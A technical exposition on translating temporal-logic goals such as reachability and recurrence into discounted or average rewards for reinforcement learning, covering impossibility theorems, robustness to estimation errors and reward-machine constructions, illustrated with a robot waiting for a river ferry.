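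1. Set p = 1 and q = 0, so that jumping always works and the ferry never comes. Let A be the return of jumping and then staying in b forever, and let B be the return of waiting forever. Only jumping satisfies F b, so A must be greater than B. Let d = A − B.
2. The rewards and γ do not depend on p and q, so A, B and d stay the same when we change p and q. Choose a number of steps t so large that γᵗ/(1 − γ) is at most d/4. Everything after the first t steps then adds at most d/4 to any return.
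3. Choose q above 0 but so small that the ferry comes within t steps with probability at most (1 − γ)d/4. No return exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so the runs with an early ferry add at most d/4 to the value of waiting. In all other runs, the first t steps are the same as in waiting forever, so the return is at most B + d/4. The value of waiting is therefore at most B + d/2, which equals A − d/2.
4. Choose p below 1 but so close to 1 that pA is greater than A − d/2. The value of jumping is at least pA, so jumping beats waiting.

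With these values of p and q, jumping is the best policy for the reward, but it reaches b with probability p < 1, while waiting reaches b with probability 1. The reward machine therefore fails for these probabilities, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof works because a discounted return depends almost entirely on the first t steps, and the ferry can be so rare that a ferry that comes late and one that never comes almost always look the same during those steps.

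### More memory does not help

The proof does not require a reward machine to have finitely many states, so Alur and colleagues conclude that it also covers rewards that depend on the entire history, as long as the rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Some such limit is necessary. Suppose the agent receives a reward of γ⁻ᵏ for first reaching b at step k. The discount cancels out, so every run that reaches b has a return of exactly 1, and the expected return equals the probability of reaching b. But this reward grows without bound as k increases, and with γ = 0.99 it is about 23,000 at step 1,000. A reward machine in a finite environment can give only finitely many different rewards, so it cannot produce this one.

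In other cases, a reward falls short because it lacks memory. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that must reach a goal without first entering a bad state. The agent's first action leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. Its second action leads safely to the goal with probability 1 − p, but otherwise traps the agent in a bad state forever. The first action always violates the requirement, so the second is better for every p below 1.

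Suppose the agent receives 1 for reaching the goal and −r for each step in a bad state, with γ = 0.8. If p is 0.1, the second action is better whenever r is above 0.16, but if p is 0.3, no value of r makes it better. The first action incurs the penalty once for certain, while the second has probability p of incurring it at every step from then on, for a discounted total of r/(1 − 0.8) = 5r. Once p reaches 1/5, the second action's expected penalty is therefore at least as large as the first's, whatever the value of r.

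A reward machine solves this problem by giving a reward of 1 at the goal only if the agent has not entered a bad state. The first action then earns nothing, and the second has a positive expected reward whenever p is below 1. In the river example, remembering past states doesn't help because the discount itself causes the failure.

### The same proof covers GF b

Alur and colleagues state the theorem for F b and add that a small change to the proof gives the same result for safety goals. Their counterexample also covers the recurrent goal GF b, because an agent that reaches the target state stays there forever.

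In the river, too, a run that reaches b stays there, so it satisfies F b, GF b and FG b, while a run that never reaches b satisfies none of them. Each policy therefore has the same probability of satisfying each of the three goals, so a reward that worked for GF b here would also work for F b. Since F b has no optimality-preserving translation into a discounted reward machine, GF b has none either.

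### A good discount factor for each environment, but none for all

At the river with p = 0.9, waiting has the higher discounted value exactly when

1 − γ < q / (9(1 − q)).

| Chance q that the ferry comes at each step | γ must be above about |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.988 |
| 0.01 | 0.9989 |
| 0.001 | 0.99989 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99999989 |

The number 1/(1 − γ) roughly measures how many future steps contribute significantly to a discounted reward. For small q, this number must be about nine times the ferry's average waiting time.

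Every q above 0 has a suitable γ, but every γ fails for some smaller q. With γ = 0.9999, for example, the agent correctly waits if q is 0.001. If q is 0.0005, waiting is worth about 0.83 and jumping about 0.90, so the agent jumps. The first of the following statements is therefore true and the second is false:

- For every P, there is a γ such that the best policies for the discounted reward are best for the goal.
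- There is a γ such that, for every P, the best policies for the discounted reward are best for the goal.

An optimality-preserving translation requires the second statement to hold, because the designer must choose γ without knowing P. By Theorem 1, changing the reward as well as γ does not help.

The first statement also holds beyond the river example. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, prove that every finite MDP with rewards has a threshold below 1, called the Blackwell discount factor. For any γ above this threshold, every policy that maximizes the discounted return also maximizes the long-run average reward. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in b and never leaves b after reaching it, the long-run average equals the probability of reaching b, so such a policy is also best for F b.

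The proof compares policies in pairs. The discounted value of a fixed deterministic memoryless policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the difference between two such values is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many points. A finite MDP has finitely many of these policies and finitely many states, so there is some γ below 1 above which the ranking of the policies at each state no longer changes.

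Calculating a safe γ in advance requires knowing something about P. Grand-Clément and Petrik give a formula that uses the number of states, the size of the rewards and a common denominator of all the probabilities. For the river, with four states and a denominator of 1,000, the formula gives 1 − γ as roughly 10⁻²¹⁷, although 10⁻⁴ is already small enough.

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues improve these bounds in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026), but their bounds also need a common denominator M. Any bound needs some information of this kind, because in the river example the threshold approaches 1 as q shrinks. They also construct a chain of n states with transition probabilities of 1/M. As M grows, the gap between the chain's threshold and 1 shrinks like 1/Mⁿ⁻¹, which is as fast as their general bound allows. Several rare events in a row can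 therefore require a discount factor far closer to 1 than a single ferry does.

### Changing the environment as well

The reductions so far change only the objective. Alur and colleagues also study reductions that change both the objective and the environment. Because the agent does not know P, it must be able to simulate the new environment using the old one.

In a step-wise sampling-based reduction, each new state x contains an old state β(x). When the agent takes a new action c in x, the simulator does one of two things:

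- It moves to a new state that contains the same old state, without using the old environment.
- It chooses an old action a, takes one step in the old environment, and moves to a new state that contains the result.

The probability of moving from x to y in the new environment is therefore

P̄(x, c, y) = μ(x, c, y) + Σₐ α(a | x, c) · ν(x, c, a, y) · P(β(x), a, β(y)).

Here μ is the probability of moving to y without a step in the old environment, α is the probability of choosing the old action a, and ν is the weight that the simulator gives to y after the step. The designer chooses all three without knowing P, and also supplies a function f that turns each policy for the new environment into one for the old environment. The reduction preserves optimality if f turns best policies into best policies for every P.

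The product of an environment and an automaton or reward machine has this form. Another example is merging several discount factors into one. Suppose γ is 0.9 in some states and 0.99 in the others. The new environment uses 0.99 everywhere, but whenever the agent acts in one of the 0.9 states, the simulator sends it with probability 1/11 to an extra state where it earns nothing more. The designer also multiplies the rewards in the 0.9 states by 1.1. The expected reward from a step in those states is then unchanged, because 10/11 × 1.1 = 1, and the effective discount there is 10/11 × 0.99 = 0.9, so every policy keeps its value.

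Several published reductions from LTL to rewards are step-wise in this sense, but each needs a parameter close enough to 1, and how close depends on P.

### Robustness

A learner has only an estimate of its environment, so it matters whether a small error in the estimate can lead to a bad policy. Two environments are δ-close if they have the same states, actions, initial state and labels, and each transition probability differs by at most δ. An objective is robust if, for every environment M and every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that every policy that is optimal in an environment δ-close to M has a value in M within ε of the optimal value in M.

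F b is not robust. Suppose the ferry never comes, so q is 0, but the learner estimates q as one in a million. Under this estimate, waiting reaches b with probability 1 and jumping with probability 0.9, so every best policy waits. In the true environment, waiting never reaches b. A more accurate estimate does not help unless it is exactly 0.

Alur and colleagues show the same for safety goals in their Theorem 7. In the true environment, one action keeps the agent safe forever and the other leads to an unsafe state. In the estimate, the first action has a probability δ of leading to an unsafe state each time the agent takes it, and the second has a probability δ of leading to a place that is safe forever. Repeating the first action forever therefore fails with probability 1 in the estimate, while the second succeeds with probability δ. The best policy in the estimate takes the second action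 immediately, which always fails in the true environment.

This example strengthens an earlier one by Littman and colleagues. In theirs, the true environment has one action that never fails and one that eventually fails. If the safe action has a tiny chance of failure in the estimate, both actions eventually fail there with probability 1, and the learner has no reason to prefer either. In the newer example, every policy that is best in the estimate is useless in the true environment.

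Discounted returns, by contrast, are robust. The reason is the simulation lemma, which limits how much the value of a policy can differ between two similar environments. Suppose the rewards are the same in both and lie between 0 and 1, and let e be the largest total difference between the next-state probabilities for any state and action, adding up the absolute differences. According to the original lemma, the two values differ by at most

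γe / (2(1 − γ)²).

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the original proof overestimates how errors build up, because it lets the two environments drift apart by more than the total probability of 1. They prove that the largest possible difference is exactly

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e/2)).

For e = 0.002, which corresponds to moving 0.001 of the probability from one next state to another, the formulas give:

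| γ | Largest possible return | Original bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.089 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99,990 | 9,091 |

In the worst case, one environment keeps the agent forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the other, the agent has a probability e/2 at each step of moving permanently from that state to one that gives no reward. For the goal "stay in the first state forever", any e above 0 reduces the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0. But when e is small, it has the same effect on the discounted return as lowering the discount factor slightly.

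In the true environment, the value of a policy that is best in the estimate is therefore at most twice this difference below that of the truly best policy. The first policy's value may be lower there than in the estimate, and the truly best policy's value may be higher, but each of these gaps is at most the difference in the lemma. For a fixed γ, the difference shrinks to zero as e does, so discounted returns are robust.

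As the last row of the table shows, raising γ makes a policy's value more sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities. With γ = 0.9999, the robot correctly waits for a ferry that comes with probability 0.001 per step, but an error of 0.001 in a transition probability can change a policy's value by 91% of the largest possible return.

### No robust reduction to a robust objective

A reduction is robust if, for every environment and every ε > 0, there is an ε′ > 0 such that f maps every policy within ε′ of the best in the new task to a policy within ε of the best in the old one. Learners need this property because they usually find only near-optimal policies. A robust reduction also preserves optimality, since f maps a policy that is best in the new task to one that is within every ε of the best in the old task.

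Theorem 8 of Alur and colleagues rules out a robust step-wise reduction from safety goals to any robust objective that always has a best policy, such as discounted rewards in a finite environment.

To prove it, take the true environment M and the estimate M_δ from the safety example, and suppose that a robust reduction exists.

1. M and M_δ differ only in their transition probabilities, so the reduction produces the same new states, the same new objective and the same f for both. By the formula for P̄, the two new environments are also δ-close.
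2. Because the reduction is robust, there is an ε′ such that policies within ε′ of the best in the new version of M become policies within 1/2 of the best in M.
3. Because the new objective is robust, we can choose δ so small that every policy that is best in the new version of M_δ is within ε′ of the best in the new version of M.
4. Let σ be a best policy in the new version of M_δ. The reduction preserves optimality, so f(σ) is best in M_δ. By steps 2 and 3, f(σ) is also within 1/2 of the best in M. But every policy that is best in M_δ has a satisfaction probability of 0 in M, where the best is 1.

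Step 4 needs the stronger safety example because, in the version by Littman and colleagues, all policies are equally good in the estimate, so f(σ) could be the right policy by luck. The proof also works for F b and GF b if M is the river without a ferry and M_δ is the river with a ferry that comes with probability δ.

A robust reduction may use an ε′ that depends on P, so it may be too weak to give a PAC guarantee. The theorem shows that even such a reduction is impossible here, which does not follow from the fact that safety goals are not PAC-learnable.

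Theorem 1 rules out only reductions that keep the environment fixed. Theorem 8 rules out only robust reductions that take at most one step in the old environment for each step in the new one, although its proof extends to any fixed limit on the number of steps. Palasamudram and colleagues describe this framework more broadly, as ruling out any reduction from reachability to discounted rewards.

### What has become of the open problems

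The two theorems do not rule out a reduction that changes the environment and preserves optimality exactly but is not robust. In Open Problem 2, Alur and colleagues ask whether any step-wise reduction from LTL to limit-average or discounted rewards preserves optimality without knowledge of P.

There is a step-wise reduction to limit-average rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* constructs an optimality-preserving translation to reward machines with limit-average rewards. The paper presents this translation as the solution to a different open problem, but combining the environment with the reward machine turns it into a step-wise reduction. The reduction is also robust, which is consistent with Theorem 8 because limit-average rewards are not a robust objective.

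No step-wise reduction to discounted rewards appears to preserve optimality for F b. The following argument is a deduction from the definitions, not a published theorem. Suppose such a reduction exists, and apply it to the river with p = 0.9.

1. The new transition probabilities change continuously with q. Since γ is fixed and below 1, the discounted value of each memoryless policy in the new environment also changes continuously with q.
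2. The new environment is finite, so it has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies. For each q, at least one of them is best.
3. Let q take the values 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Some policy σ must be best for infinitely many of these values. No other policy has a higher value at any of them, so by continuity no other policy has a higher value at q = 0. Hence σ is also best when the ferry never comes.
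4. The function f does not depend on q, so f(σ) is the same policy throughout. It must be best for F b when q is above 0, which means that it waits with probability 1. It must also be best when q is 0, which means that it jumps. No policy does both.

This argument applies even to reductions that are not robust, so for discounted rewards it goes further than Theorem 8. It also applies to GF b, because the robot never leaves b. It is consistent with the reductions that work for a large enough γ, because γ can depend on P in those reductions.

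Open Problem 3 is whether a robust reduction from LTL to discounted rewards exists when each new step can contain any number of old steps. A single new step could be "wait until the ferry comes". However long the ferry took, the discount would apply only once, so waiting would have a higher value than jumping for every q above 0. Neither impossibility argument applies, because the probability that this step ends in b goes from 0 to 1 as soon as q rises above 0. But if q is 0, the step never ends, and the agent cannot tell an endless step from a long one. Alur and colleagues warn that such an environment could be hard to simulate even if the reduction exists. The problem still appears to be open.

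## Visiting a state infinitely often: rewards per visit and average rewards

In the river example, a robot that reached b stayed there, so GF b required nothing beyond F b. With most recurrent goals, the agent leaves b and has to come back. The obvious reward for such a goal is 1 for every visit to b or, for a general formula, to an accepting state of the product MDP. A run that satisfies the goal then collects infinitely many rewards, and a run that violates it collects only finitely many. Discounting makes both totals finite, so the return depends on how soon and how often the visits come.

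### A reward for every visit

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, show the problem with a choice between two actions:

- A leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step, for ever.
- B leads with probability α to an accepting state where the agent stays for ever, so that every step counts as a visit. Otherwise B leads to a dead end with no accepting state.

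A satisfies the goal with probability 1 and B with probability α. Counting from the first visit, the discounted values are:

- A: 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²)
- B: α(1 + γ + γ² + …) = α/(1 − γ)

Since 1 − γ² = (1 − γ)(1 + γ), B has the higher value exactly when

α > 1/(1 + γ).

For γ = 0.99 and α = 0.9, A is worth about 50 and B is worth 90. The agent chooses B and fails one time in ten, although A never fails.

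| γ | B has the higher value if α is above about |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.909 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.526 |
| 0.99 | 0.503 |
| 0.9999 | 0.50003 |

Voloshin and colleagues write that B is worth more than A for any γ once α is above 1/2, but their formula gives that threshold only in the limit as γ approaches 1. For example, with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, A is worth 1.33 and B only 1.2, so the agent correctly chooses A. At γ = 0.9 the values are 5.3 and 6, and the agent chooses B.

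Raising γ therefore makes the error more common here, whereas it removed the error at the river. With α = 0.9, the agent chooses A only if γ is below about 0.11. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent either to this choice or to the original river, where γ must be above about 0.99989. No discount factor meets both conditions, so a reward of 1 per visit fails in this environment even if the designer knows all the probabilities.

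### Average rewards

Limit-average rewards do not favour early steps over late ones, so they can capture some goals exactly. Alur and colleagues prove that reachability and safety goals have optimality-preserving translations into limit-average rewards (Theorem 2). For F b, the reward machine gives 1 at every step from the first visit to b onwards. A run that reaches b has an average of 1 and any other run has an average of 0, so the expected average equals the satisfaction probability. At the river, waiting for the ferry now earns 1 and jumping earns 0.9. For G safe, the machine gives 1 at every step until the first unsafe one and 0 from then on.

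Rewarding each visit still fails if the agent maximizes its average reward. Action A earns an average of 1/2 and action B earns an average of α, so the agent still prefers B whenever α is above 1/2. The average measures how often visits occur, but GF b is true whether b holds at every step or once every million steps.

A designer could try to reward visits regardless of their frequency. For example, a reward machine could give 1 whenever b held in the current step or the one before. A then yields 1 per step and B yields α, so the agent chooses A. But if A's loop visits b only once every 20 steps, A yields 2/20 = 0.1 per step, and the agent again prefers B. Extending the window from 2 steps to 20 fixes this case, but the same problem remains for a loop of 1,000 steps.

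### No machine that reads only labels is enough

Theorem 3 of Alur and colleagues shows that every design of this kind fails. It concerns abstract reward machines, which update their state and set their reward from the labels alone. Such a machine does not refer to any particular environment's states or actions, so a designer could write one machine for GF b and use it in every environment. But for any such machine with limit-average rewards, there is an environment in which some policy is best for the reward but not for GF b.

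The proof assumes that a suitable machine exists, with rewards between 0 and 1, and derives a contradiction.

1. Call a cycle of machine states positive if b holds at every step of it, and negative if b holds at none. Some environment offers the agent a choice between repeating a given positive cycle for ever and repeating a given negative one for ever. Only the first choice satisfies GF b, so the positive cycle must have the higher average reward. The machine has finitely many such cycles, so there is an ε > 0 by which every positive cycle beats every negative one.
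2. Lead the machine into a set of states that it can never leave and in which every state can reach every other. From there, feed it empty labels until some state u repeats. This gives a negative cycle through u, with some length k and average reward r. Feeding it b in state u and then steering it back to u gives a second loop, with some length k′.
3. Repeat the negative cycle m times, follow the second loop once, and continue this pattern for ever. Since b holds at least once per round, GF b is true. The average reward is at most r + k′/(mk + k′), and a large enough m makes the second term at most ε/2.
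4. Let the agent choose between this pattern, which it gets for certain, and a gamble that leads to a positive cycle with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. The positive cycle earns at least ε/2 more than the pattern. If p is close enough to 1, the gamble therefore has the higher expected average, but it satisfies GF b only with probability p, and the pattern satisfies it with probability 1.

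The example with actions A and B is the smallest case of this proof. For the machine that gives reward 1 when b holds and 0 otherwise, the two loops each have length 1. With m = 1, the pattern alternates between no b and b, as action A does, and the gamble is action B.

During a long wait, the labels are the same whether or not b is going to return. The environment's states can differ, since a robot on the bank where the ferry lands is in a different state from a robot at the bottom of the river. Theorem 3 does not cover machines that read the states and actions of the particular environment they are built for. In their Open Problem 1, Alur and colleagues asked whether such machines could translate all of LTL into limit-average rewards.

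### Rewards that read the state but have no memory

The answer is yes, but only if the reward has memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* first shows what goes wrong without memory, using the goal "visit the petrol station exactly once". A car at home can stay or drive to the petrol station, from which it returns home. The environment is deterministic, and the designer knows it fully.

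Every run that satisfies the goal waits at home for some number of steps, makes one trip, and then stays at home forever. The trip takes finitely many steps, so it doesn't affect the long-run average, which equals the reward for staying at home. A car that never leaves home has the same average. If making the trip and then staying at home maximizes the average reward, so does never leaving, which satisfies the goal with probability 0. Therefore no reward that depends only on the current transition works here.

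A reward machine with three states solves this case. Its states record whether there have been no trips, one trip or more than one, and it gives a reward of 1 per step only while there has been exactly one. The automaton for the goal has the same states, so remembering the automaton's state is enough.

GF b needs a different kind of memory. An appendix to the same paper proves that, when the probabilities are unknown, memoryless rewards fail even for this goal, which only requires infinitely many visits to states labeled b. The environment in the proof amounts to a river with a return ferry. A robot on the near bank can jump or wait. Jumping takes it to the far bank, which is labeled b, with probability p and otherwise leaves it in the river, and both outcomes are permanent. Each time it waits, the ferry comes with probability q, takes it to a pier that is also labeled b, and returns it to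 the near bank on the next step.

Let x be the reward for a step of waiting without a ferry, and y the reward for a step on the far bank after a jump. If p = 1 and q = 0, only jumping satisfies GF b, so y must be greater than x. Now let q be slightly above 0 and p slightly below 1. Waiting then has an average reward close to x, because ferry trips are rare, and jumping has an average reward close to y. The agent therefore jumps, although only waiting satisfies GF b with probability 1.

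The right reward for a step of waiting depends on whether the ferry runs at all. The designer does not know this in advance, but one trip is enough to show that it does.

### The translation when the possible transitions are known

The paper's positive result comes in two stages. In the first, the designer knows which transitions have positive probability but not how probable they are. This is enough to find the end components of the product.

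An agent can stay inside an accepting end component without visiting its accepting states. The construction therefore uses accepting simple end components, in which each state has exactly one allowed action. With probability 1, an agent that takes only these actions visits every state of the component, including the accepting one, infinitely often.

Every accepting end component contains a simple one. If a state has two or more allowed actions, we keep one that starts a path to an accepting state without returning to the starting state. We then delete one of the others, along with any states the agent can no longer reach, and repeat until each state has one action.

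The designer makes a numbered list of simple components that together cover every state lying in one. In each of these states, the machine prescribes the action of the lowest-numbered component that contains the state. It then gives rewards as follows:

- 1 for each step from a state in a listed component, as long as the agent has always taken the prescribed action in such states
- 0 for every other step, and 0 for ever after the agent has once taken a different action in a listed component

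The second rule can punish an agent that leaves one good component for another. This does no harm, because the agent could already satisfy the goal with probability 1 from where it was. An agent that follows the prescribed actions may also move between overlapping components, but only to ones with lower numbers, so it eventually stays in one.

With probability 1, every run has an average reward of 0 or 1. Write R(π) for the expected average reward of a policy π. As before, V(π) is its satisfaction probability and V* the highest possible one. The proof needs two facts:

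1. R(π) ≤ V(π) for every policy. A run has an average of 1 only if it settles in a simple accepting component, and with probability 1 such a run satisfies the goal.
2. For every policy π there is a policy π′ with R(π′) ≥ V(π). The policy π′ copies π until it enters a listed component and takes the prescribed actions from then on. With probability 1, a run that satisfies the goal enters such a component, and π′ earns 1 at every step after that.

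By the second fact, the highest possible average reward is at least V*. If π earns within ε of the highest average, then

V(π) ≥ R(π) ≥ V* − ε.

This shows that the translation preserves optimality when ε = 0, and that for ε > 0, near-optimal policies for the reward are also near-optimal for the goal, with no increase in the error.

At the river with the return ferry, the near bank and the pier form a simple accepting component, in which the prescribed action on the near bank is to wait. Waiting earns 1 per step whether the ferry comes every second step or once in a million steps. In the earlier example, both steps of A's loop earn 1, so A averages 1 and B averages α.

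### The translation without that knowledge

In the second stage, the designer does not know which transitions are possible, so the machine records the ones that occur. Its state consists of the current automaton state, the set E of product transitions that have occurred so far, and a flag that is up or down. The machine treats E as the complete set of possible transitions. For each possible E, the designer prepares a list of simple accepting components, as in the first stage.

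The machine starts with an empty record and the flag up, and follows these rules at each step:

- It gives a reward of 1 if the flag is up and the current state lies in a component on the list for E. Otherwise it gives 0.
- If the transition is new, it adds the transition to E and raises the flag.
- If the transition is already in E and the agent took an action other than the prescribed one in a listed component, it lowers the flag. The flag then stays down until the next new transition.

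The flag can rise again because a new transition may change the list of components, so an action that was wrong under the old list may be right under the new one.

For GF b at the river, we can treat the pier and the far bank as the accepting states. A robot that waits then goes through these stages:

| What happens | New transition in E | Reward per step afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The robot waits and no ferry comes | near bank to near bank | 0 |
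| The ferry takes it across | near bank to pier | 0 |
| The ferry brings it back | pier to near bank | 1, for as long as it keeps waiting |

If q is 0.001, the robot waits about 1,000 steps for its first ferry without any reward, but those steps do not affect the long-run average, which is 1. If q is 0, the ferry never comes and the average is 0. Unlike a discounted return with a fixed γ, the average reward of waiting therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as q rises above 0, just as the satisfaction probability does.

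The record can also be misleading. Suppose the ferry sinks on one trip in a million. After the first safe return trip, E contains a component that does not exist in the real environment, and the machine gives 1 per step. If the robot keeps waiting, the ferry eventually sinks with probability 1, and the robot earns nothing from then on. With q = 0.001, this takes about a billion steps on average, but a finite number of rewards does not affect the long-run average, which is 0. GF b is also false on this run, so the reward and the formula agree.

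The general proof that R(π) ≤ V(π) uses the same reasoning. A run has an average reward of 1 only if it settles in a component of its own record and repeats that component's actions forever. If any of these actions had another possible outcome, however rare, that outcome would eventually occur with probability 1. So with probability 1, the component is real, meaning that it already includes every possible outcome of its actions.

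For the second fact, π′ copies π until it enters a simple accepting component of the true environment, then keeps to that component's actions. It eventually takes every transition there, after which no new ones appear, so the flag stays up and every later step earns 1. The learner does not know the true transitions on which π′ depends, but the proof requires only that π′ exists. Neither fact depends on the size of any probability, so a single machine works for every P. This result, Theorem 12 of the paper, covers all LTL formulas and settles Open Problem 1.

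### The cost of the record

The machine needs a separate state for every possible set E, and the number of such sets is exponential in the number of possible product transitions. For example, the building with two rooms and a corridor has five state-action pairs, each with up to three next states. With the three-state automaton for alternating between the rooms, the product has up to 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 transitions. The machine then has up to 2 × 3 × 2⁴⁵ states, or about 200 trillion.

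If the designer knows which transitions are possible, four states are enough, three from the automaton and one for an agent that has left its component. The designer can then also find suitable components in polynomial time. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that its machine is the smallest possible.

A program can update the record as it goes instead of storing the whole machine, because E changes at most 45 times along any one run in the building. But the best action may depend on the record, and a learner that treats each combination of product state and record as a separate state has far more to learn than in the product alone.

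### Why the earlier impossibility results still hold

Neither Theorem 1 nor Theorem 3 of Alur and colleagues rules out this translation. Theorem 1 rules out translations into discounted rewards, but this one uses average rewards. Theorem 3 concerns average rewards, but only for machines that read just labels. The new machine reads states and actions, and the designer builds a different one for each environment's set of states. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* points out this difference.

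The translation also does not make GF b PAC-learnable, because limit-average rewards are not PAC-learnable either. A learner that watches the unreliable ferry for a million steps will probably see a perfect reward at every step after the first return trip, and it cannot tell from those rewards that waiting is certain to fail. The paper does provide an algorithm that finds a best policy in the limit by solving discounted problems with γ closer and closer to 1.

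### A smaller machine for environments without dead ends

Most algorithms for average rewards have guarantees only for communicating environments, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The record-keeping machine breaks this condition because E never shrinks, so the agent can never return to a state with a smaller record. The earlier paper *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2022) uses a much smaller machine that works for fewer environments and goals.

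They assume that the environment is communicating and that the goal is an absolute liveness property. A goal is an absolute liveness property if some sequence satisfies it and adding any finite beginning to a satisfying sequence gives another satisfying sequence. F b, GF b and FG b have this property. G safe does not, because one unsafe step at the start makes it false, and neither does "visit the petrol station exactly once".

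Under these assumptions, the highest satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1. If the agent can satisfy the goal at all, it can reach a suitable component with probability 1. So a reward per visit can work here, even though it fails for actions A and B. The dead end behind B cannot exist in a communicating environment. If B fails, the agent can return and retry until it succeeds, so choosing the faster loop no longer reduces the satisfaction probability.

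The product with the automaton can still have dead ends. For the goal (FG a) ∨ (FG ¬a), the automaton has to guess which half will hold from some point on, and it cannot change its guess later. Kazemi and colleagues therefore give the agent an extra action that resets the automaton to its initial state and leaves the environment as it is. The reward is 1 for each accepting transition, a negative number c for each reset, and 0 otherwise. The product is now communicating, because the agent can return to the environment's initial state, reset the automaton, and then reach any other state of the product.

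The penalty must be large enough to stop the agent from resetting forever. Suppose a memoryless policy in the product resets in a fraction f of its steps. Its average reward is at most fc + (1 − f), which is negative if c is below −1/f. A policy that eventually stops resetting has an average reward of at least 0, so it is better. For instance, if a policy can reset once every 500 steps, c must be below −500 for this argument to hold.

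Therefore, an optimal memoryless policy eventually stops resetting. If its average reward is positive, every part of the product where it can settle has that same average, since otherwise the agent could travel from a worse part to a better one. Each of these parts then contains an accepting transition, so the policy satisfies the goal with probability 1. If the best average is 0, no policy can satisfy the goal with positive probability.

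This is not an optimality-preserving translation in the strict sense, for two reasons. First, the safe value of c depends on how rare the resets can be, which depends on the unknown probabilities. Second, the result covers only memoryless policies in the product. With memory, an agent given FG a in a two-state environment could stay in a for one step, leave and reset, then stay for two steps, leave and reset, and keep lengthening its stays. The interruptions become so rare that the average reward is the same as for staying in a forever, but FG a is false. The first problem does not arise for GF b, because an automaton with accepting transitions needs only one state for this goal. A reset then achieves nothing, so any negative c is enough.

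Kazemi and colleagues tested the method on ten communicating environments with absolute liveness goals, against two earlier methods based on discounting. In one experiment, the agent learned in a single run, without resets. The team sampled 200 combinations of settings for each method and environment, and trained for 10 million steps with each. In many environments, the earlier methods did not produce a successful policy with any of the sampled settings. With the new method, at least some settings in every environment led to a satisfaction probability of 1.

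When the team let the earlier methods reset the environment and tuned all the settings by hand, the new method was sometimes faster and sometimes slower. On a small frozen lake, it took 1 second and the others took 20 and 10. On the "doublegrid" task, it took 16 seconds and the others took about 3. A penalty of −1 was enough in eight of the ten environments, but one needed −2 and another −150, so in practice c may need tuning too. All ten environments meet the method's assumptions, so the experiments did not test environments with dead ends, where rewards per visit fail.

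### Visits that become ever rarer

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of this work, extends the method to weakly communicating environments. These may also contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. Adding or removing a finite beginning of a run must then not change whether the goal holds, a condition that GF b meets.

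They also consider an agent that has to satisfy a temporal goal and, among the policies that do so, earn the highest average of some other reward. Their example has two states. The goal is GF a, but the agent earns 1 per step only for staying in the state without a. Suppose it repeatedly stays there for k steps, visits the state with a, and returns. The trip there and back takes two steps without reward, so the average is k/(k + 2). With k = 198, this is 0.99.

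A larger k is always better, so no fixed k is best. More generally, a policy with finite memory that satisfies GF a with probability 1 must visit a in some positive fraction f of its steps, so its average is at most 1 − f. A policy that increases k after every visit keeps visiting a forever, but the frequency of its visits falls to zero, so it satisfies GF a and has an average of exactly 1. This policy needs unlimited memory.

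To find good policies with finite memory, Kazemi and colleagues add a switch to the reward machine. Normally the agent earns the other reward, but at each step the switch turns on with a small probability β. The agent then receives a penalty at every step until it makes an accepting transition, which turns the switch off. Resets carry a further penalty. For any ε > 0, if β is small enough and the reset penalties are large enough, every best memoryless policy for this machine satisfies the goal with the highest possible probability and earns within ε of the best average. The required values again depend on the environment. In the two-state example, the learned policy satisfied GF a with probability 1 and had an average reward of 0.999.

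## Discounting only at accepting states

An ordinary discount reduces the value of a reward for every step before it. This is why an agent that earns 1 per visit prefers the gamble B to the loop A, although A never fails. Several schemes apply the discount only when the run visits an accepting state of the product MDP, so the time between visits has little or no effect on the return.

### A small chance of ending the run

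*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Ernst Moritz Hahn and co-authors, adds a state t to the product. Whenever the run makes an accepting transition, such as a step out of an accepting state, it moves to t with probability 1 − ζ and stays there forever; otherwise it continues as before. The agent's new goal is to reach t.

Suppose ζ = 0.99. A run that keeps making accepting transitions has a 1% chance of ending at each one, so it reaches t with probability 1, however long it takes from one to the next. If a run would make only K accepting transitions in the original product, it reaches t with probability 1 − ζᴷ. The probability that a policy reaches t is therefore

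E[1 − ζᴷ],

where ζᴷ counts as 0 if K is infinite. Loop A now scores 1 and gamble B scores α, so the agent chooses A for every ζ between 0 and 1.

The score is too high for policies whose runs make many accepting transitions and then fail. With ζ = 0.99, a run that makes exactly 100 accepting transitions violates the goal but still reaches t with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63.

The proof bounds this error using the fact that, under a memoryless policy, a run eventually settles in a set of states that it never leaves. If the run fails, that set has no accepting transitions, so K counts only the accepting transitions before the run settles. Since 1 − ζᴷ is at most K(1 − ζ), the probability of reaching t exceeds the satisfaction probability by at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles.

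There are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies. Let d be the difference between the highest satisfaction probability and the next highest, and let f_max be the largest f. If

(1 − ζ) · f_max < d,

then every such policy that is best for reaching t is also best for the original goal. Both f_max and d depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

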